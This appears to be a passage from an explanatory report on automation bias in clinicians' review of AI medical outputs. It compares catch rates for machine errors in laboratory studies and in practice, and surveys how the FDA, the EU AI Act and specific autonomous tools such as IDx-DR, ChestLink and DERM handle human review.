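A second reviewer may find what the first one missed. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study in which doctors in training edited a smaller share of AI-generated discharge summaries. The senior physicians who then reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that had begun as AI drafts. The hospital responded by linking each fact in a summary to its source. If reviewers miss errors mostly because they don't look things up, these links should help them catch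 more errors than a reminder to be vigilant would.

### Rare errors and planted ones

How often clinicians catch a machine's errors can be compared between the laboratory and practice, although no two of these studies used the same task. *Black Box Warning*, a review article, cites an electrocardiogram study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. The study involved real patients, since about 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

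| Setting | What the reviewer had to notice | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Fabricated statements in medical information | 16% |
| Laboratory | Wrong category for a mammogram | 20% to 46% |
| Laboratory | Omissions from a summary | 50% |
| Laboratory | Wrong classification of a heart sound | 58% |
| Practice | Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 27% |
| Practice | Wrong reading of an electrocardiogram | About 75% |
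| Practice | Unsupported statements in a discharge summary | 82% |

Reviewers in routine practice did somewhat better than those in laboratory studies, but results varied much more within each setting than between the two. Within one emergency department, the same doctors caught 82% of one kind of error and 27% of another. The kind of error probably matters more than whether the reviewer is in a study or in routine practice. Reviewers do well when they can see the evidence that the machine is wrong, as when a doctor reads a computer's interpretation of a heart tracing with the tracing in view.

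That is a reason not to apply the catch rate from one task to another. Whether a laboratory study would predict practice on the same task is harder to say, because some laboratory conditions probably raise the catch rate and others lower it. Errors are far more common in the laboratory. Dratsch's suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main cases, and ChatGPT's altered suggestions were wrong in half. If people miss more when targets are rare, as the results with planted mammograms suggest, reviewers at work will catch a smaller share of a good machine's errors. Participants may also suspect that a study of AI advice will include some bad advice, and so check more carefully. That effect may be small, since most participants in the heart-sound trial didn't notice when the machine became wrong every time.

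However, a reviewer at work can ask the patient, open the record or call a colleague. These checks should help most with errors that contradict something the reviewer knows or can look up. They help little if she has no reason to doubt the output. The children's doctors, for example, passed the wrong expansions even though they had access to both the patient and the record.

The field studies with good catch rates don't show how well clinicians catch a reliable machine's errors, because their machines were not very reliable. The 58 discharge drafts contained 44 errors of the two types, about three for every four drafts. That trial doesn't show how well the same doctors would review drafts from a model that made one error in a thousand drafts. Errors were rare in PRAIM, but it could count only the cancers that someone found, so it can't show what share of the machine's wrong all-clears clinicians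 caught.

The rate at which clinicians wrongly override the machine may differ between laboratory and practice even more than the rate at which they catch its errors. Participants in the heart-sound trial wrongly overrode at least 9.5% of the machine's correct answers in the first block, whereas German radiologists needlessly recalled 1.2% of the women whom the AI had cleared. The tasks are very different, and a radiologist's suspicion went to a consensus conference before a woman was recalled. But hospitals can build in that kind of check, whereas a laboratory participant's decision to overrule the machine is final. A study of clinicians working alone could therefore overstate the harm that review would do in a programme with a second opinion.

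Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers find, much like the mammogram audit that Evans and colleagues proposed. A hospital would have to intercept any planted errors the reviewers missed before they reached a patient. Planting errors also makes them more common. The doctor in the earlier example, who meets one real error in ten days, would meet eleven errors in that time if the hospital planted one a day, which would give her more reason to keep looking than she has on an ordinary day.

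## What regulators have accepted as grounds for keeping or dropping review

Most rules that require a clinician to check a machine's output don't depend on how many errors the clinician catches. Regulators have given error rates more weight where they let a machine work without a clinician, but even there, clinicians' own error rates have seldom been decisive.

### Rules that assume a reviewer

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, so companies can sell it without going through the FDA. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the FDA revised its reading of this law on January 6, 2026, replacing guidance from 2022. It reissued the guidance on January 29. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

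- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

AI that reads mammograms can't qualify, however carefully radiologists check it. For software that works from text and test results, much depends on the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and that the software show which patient information is missing or unknown. Some developers may also need to run usability tests. The FDA does not ask how often clinicians catch the software's errors, so a tool could qualify even if most clinicians approved its output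 without looking at the reasons.

In its guidance, the FDA says automation bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to miss something because no prompt appeared. It considers the bias worse in emergencies, when there is no time to consider other information, so it denies the exemption to software for urgent decisions. For example, the FDA does not plan to enforce device rules on a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary clinical data, but it does plan to enforce them if the tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

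Haste is only part of the reason clinicians miss errors. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed wrong suggestions on mammograms that were not urgent. The guidance also lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the outputs that can qualify for the exemption. The doctors in the children's emergency department missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations in such papers, even though they could check the records.

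Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not require a clinician to check every case. It requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera, where two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. A tool that clears normal X-rays on its own could probably comply if the hospital supervised it and could switch it off.

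The Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the date these requirements would apply to medical devices. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones this to August 2, 2028. Either way, the autonomous tools now on sale in Europe received their certificates before Article 14 applied to them.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, adopted a policy on AI in April 2024. Under the policy, a physician is responsible for her use of AI and any resulting harm. She should also have a reason for following the AI's recommendation, even if the patient does well. The policy is advice to the boards, not law. It relies on the kind of argument that Parsons and Rodman make about accountability, so it doesn't depend on what share of a machine's errors doctors catch.

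### Diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device it allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff in a primary care office photograph the retinas of an adult with diabetes, and the software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. If it finds more than mild disease, the patient goes to an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient has another test in a year.

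The evidence came from a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) at ten American primary care sites. A specialist reading centre used more detailed photographs and scans to set the reference standard for 819 patients. IDx-DR identified 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance. They tested the device where clinics would use it but did not test ophthalmologists on the same patients.

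Ophthalmologists' error rates were used as a supporting argument. Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and his colleagues have cited older studies in which ophthalmologists found as few as a third of cases when judged against standard photographs. In one of these, by Pugh and colleagues (1993), ophthalmologists examining real patients, though as part of a study, had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 99%.

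Next to 87.4%, that looks terrible. But a specificity of 99% means the ophthalmologists almost never raised a false alarm, so they were probably using a much higher threshold than the software. The formula for discriminability, used earlier for mammograms, allows a rough correction:

d′ for the ophthalmologists = z(33%) − z(1%) = −0.44 + 2.33 = 1.89

d′ for IDx-DR = z(87.4%) − z(10.5%) = 1.15 + 1.25 = 2.40

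If the ophthalmologists had accepted as many false alarms as IDx-DR, a d′ of 1.89 would have given them a sensitivity of about 74%. The gap between their sensitivity and the software's would shrink from 54 percentage points to 14. This is only an estimate, since the two studies had different patients and a specificity so close to 100% is hard to measure. If the ophthalmologists' true specificity were 98%, their corrected sensitivity would be 64%. The software is still more sensitive in both cases, but most of the 54-point difference may reflect how willing the ophthalmologists were to call an eye diseased.

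As conditions of the authorisation, the FDA requires makers of such devices to provide training for the people who take the photographs, test whether that training works, and have a protocol for judging when a technical change could affect safety. The conditions don't require makers to measure accuracy continuously in each clinic.

### Normal chest X-rays and mammograms

In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies certify medical devices and don't normally publish the evidence they assessed. Outsiders therefore rely mainly on what the company says and on research published in journals.

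Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, announced in April 2022 that its ChestLink software had won certification to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The company said ChestLink had made no clinically relevant errors in its pilot programmes. It also said that at each hospital the software first analyses past X-rays, then works under supervision, and finally reports alone.

The best independent comparison appeared a year after the certificate. Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran ChestLink on the X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals and compared its results with the reports radiologists had written in routine practice. Specialist chest radiologists set the reference standard.

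| | ChestLink | Radiologists' routine reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays identified | 99.1% | 72.3% |
| Critically abnormal X-rays identified | 99.8% | 93.5% |

Here the clinicians' figures come from practice, which is rare, but they still need careful interpretation. A radiologist may see a trivial old scar but leave it out of the report because the treating doctor doesn't need to know about it, and the study would count that as a miss. ChestLink also achieved its high sensitivity by being very cautious. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and would have sent the rest to a radiologist.

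It also cleared ten X-rays that the specialists considered abnormal, one of them critically so. Those ten were about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared. This doesn't contradict the company's claim that its pilots had no clinically relevant errors, since most of the ten may not have mattered to the patient, but the claim depends heavily on what counts as relevant.

Vara's certificate of September 2026 covers a similar task in breast screening. The strongest published evidence is PRAIM, a study of routine screening, but radiologists in that study still read the exams the AI had tagged as normal. No published trial has shown what happens to women when nobody reads those exams. The certificate lets Vara sell the software for this use, but screening programmes have their own rules, and many in Europe still require two human readers.

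Vara's monitoring of each site, described earlier, could miss a large rise in the software's errors. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year and the software clears the same share as in PRAIM, or about 12,000. At PRAIM's rates, roughly two of those women would have a cancer that a radiologist would have found. If the software deteriorated and that number tripled, the site would miss four more cancers a year. It would normally find about 130, and chance alone moves that total by about 11 from one year to the next.

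Monitoring a single site would reveal a sudden failure, such as a new scanner that makes the software clear nearly everyone, much sooner than a slow rise in missed cancers. Pooling data from many sites would help detect a slow rise if it affected all of them.

### Skin lesions and repeat prescriptions

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, is probably the closest thing to a product whose review requirement was relaxed after experience in practice. NHS staff photograph a suspicious mole or lump through a magnifying lens, and the software assesses whether it could be cancer. At first, a dermatologist reviewed the lesions that DERM classified as benign before the hospital discharged the patient. Some hospitals have since dropped this review.

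The second looks had helped build a record of how DERM performed on the patients whom general practitioners actually refer, which no laboratory study could have produced. But the dermatologist usually looked at the same photographs as DERM, and nobody takes a biopsy of a mole that both consider harmless. A melanoma that both missed would therefore be found only if the patient returned or someone checked the cancer registry. The field results were probably not the only reason for the change, since a shortage of dermatologists also made it attractive.

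In 2025 NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which technologies to use, recommended using DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. There was little data on people with black or brown skin, so a good average result may not show how well DERM works for them.

In January 2026 Utah let a company, Doctronic, use AI to renew prescriptions for common drugs, and specified when doctors' review would end. Under the plan, doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the AI would then work alone. If the doctors found no errors in those 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, even assuming they would notice every error. That may be too high for a drug with serious side effects.

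### What earned the machines their autonomy

| Tool | Main evidence on the machine | Source of clinicians' figures | Safeguard in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Trial in primary care with fixed targets | Older studies of eye examinations | Training, and a protocol for software changes |
| ChestLink | Company pilots, then a Danish study | Routine hospital reports | Supervised period at each hospital |
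| Vara | Routine screening with radiologists still reading | Routine screening | Monitoring at each site |
| DERM | Results from NHS clinics | Dermatologists' second looks | Further data collection |

Regulators judged IDx-DR against an absolute standard rather than by a direct comparison with clinicians. The published comparison of ChestLink with clinicians came too late to have decided its case. Each of the four applications was for one narrow task, and each machine refers every suspicious case to a person.

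The regulator's job is much easier when a clinician sees the machine's false alarms, because the only errors that go unchecked are then the patients it wrongly clears. The regulator can judge whether the number of such patients is tolerable without knowing how often radiologists or ophthalmologists err in routine practice. Anyone who wants to know whether patients would be better off still needs those error rates.

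### The FDA's plan for generative AI

Language models are harder to confine, because a patient can ask a chatbot about anything and the same question may get different answers on different days. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might evaluate these devices. On its page for the paper, the agency stresses that the paper does not set policy or announce what evidence companies will need.

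Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the proposal in most detail. It grades risk on two axes. One is how independently the device acts, from giving general information, through directing someone to act and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Some of the FDA's examples are:

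| | Milder consequences | Severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A developer can't lower the risk grade by adding "talk to your doctor". Devices for patients may get a higher risk grade because patients can't check the answer. The FDA would also count unnecessary alarm as harm, so it would not consider a chatbot safe if it told everyone to go to hospital.

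The FDA would then assess the device somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. The first stage is benchmarking, which means running the finished product through large sets of test cases. The FDA lists ten things to test, including whether the device recognises emergencies, asks the right follow-up questions, calculates doses correctly, admits uncertainty and performs equally well for different groups of patients. The second stage, clinical confirmation, could use any of five methods:

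- running the device on past patients' data
- running it alongside real care while hiding its output from clinicians
- having actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its output on real cases
- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

The FDA accepts laboratory results as a necessary start but not as proof of performance in a clinic because, as Lenz explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), benchmarks may miss problems that arise from how people use the device, the clinic's routines or its mix of patients. The agency also says that not every device would need a prospective study. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the risk grid would require, so nobody yet knows whether benchmarks alone would be enough evidence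 for a low-risk device.

Most of the five methods would provide little evidence about whether review should be mandatory. Hiding the output from clinicians is a good way to measure the machine's error rate on real patients, but it can't show how many errors a clinician would catch or how many correct answers she would wrongly override. Measuring those requires a study in which clinicians see the output and can act on it. The FDA does raise the possibility of measuring the clinician and device as a team, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

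### Compared with whom?

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports that the discussion paper offers two possible human standards: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice". The second seems to require error rates from routine practice, which hardly anyone has measured well. A company will be tempted to estimate the median by giving a few dozen doctors the same test cases as the device. That would be another laboratory study, and its results could be wrong in all the ways described earlier.

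Even a perfectly measured median would be the wrong standard for some clinics. If the median clinician misses 12% of cases, a device that misses 11% passes. Relying on that device would increase missed cases at a clinic whose doctors miss 8% and reduce them at one whose doctors miss 20%.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through the FDA, argues strongly for this trade, partly because pre-launch studies can bankrupt a company. Lenz says the FDA has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The agency is already trying something similar in TEMPO, a pilot that lets selected companies offer certain digital health devices and collect real-world data before authorisation.

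In one form of monitoring in the paper, independent clinicians review a sample of the device's outputs. These clinicians can miss errors, just as doctors using the device can. If the device is wrong in 2% of cases and the clinicians notice half of the errors, monitoring will show an error rate of 1%. They might catch more than a busy doctor would, since their task is to find errors, but the FDA would need to test them with known errors to find out.

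### Responses to the FDA

The comment period closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The most interesting for the question of error rates comes from ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine. It argues that the FDA should compare a device with the care patients would realistically get without it (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). In many rural and poor areas, patients would wait months for care or get none.

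A device that is less accurate than doctors can still find more cases than they do if more patients can use it. Suppose doctors find 90% of cases among the patients they see, but only 60% of patients see one in time. Doctors then find 54% of all cases, while a device with a sensitivity of 70% that everyone can use would find 70%. The FDA made a related point in 2018, noting that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor each year. But a device approved for places without doctors may also be used in places that have them, where it would miss cases that a doctor would have found.

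The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for clear criteria and worked examples, so that similar devices don't get different grades. It prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency", which fits the evidence in earlier sections that performance on one task was a poor guide to performance on another.

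The Chamber also wants the grade for consequences to reflect whether a human reviews the output before the clinical decision, and how qualified that reviewer is. This is reasonable if the reviewer catches errors. But if having a reviewer is enough to lower the grade, developers will have an incentive to add a nominal one, and the FDA will ask for less evidence about the devices whose safety depends on the reviewer.

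Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that hospitals' and doctors' groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance. The groups say the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. If the FDA agreed, the medical boards' 2024 policy would still require a doctor who accepted a wrong output to explain to her board why she followed it, even if she had no practical way of checking it.
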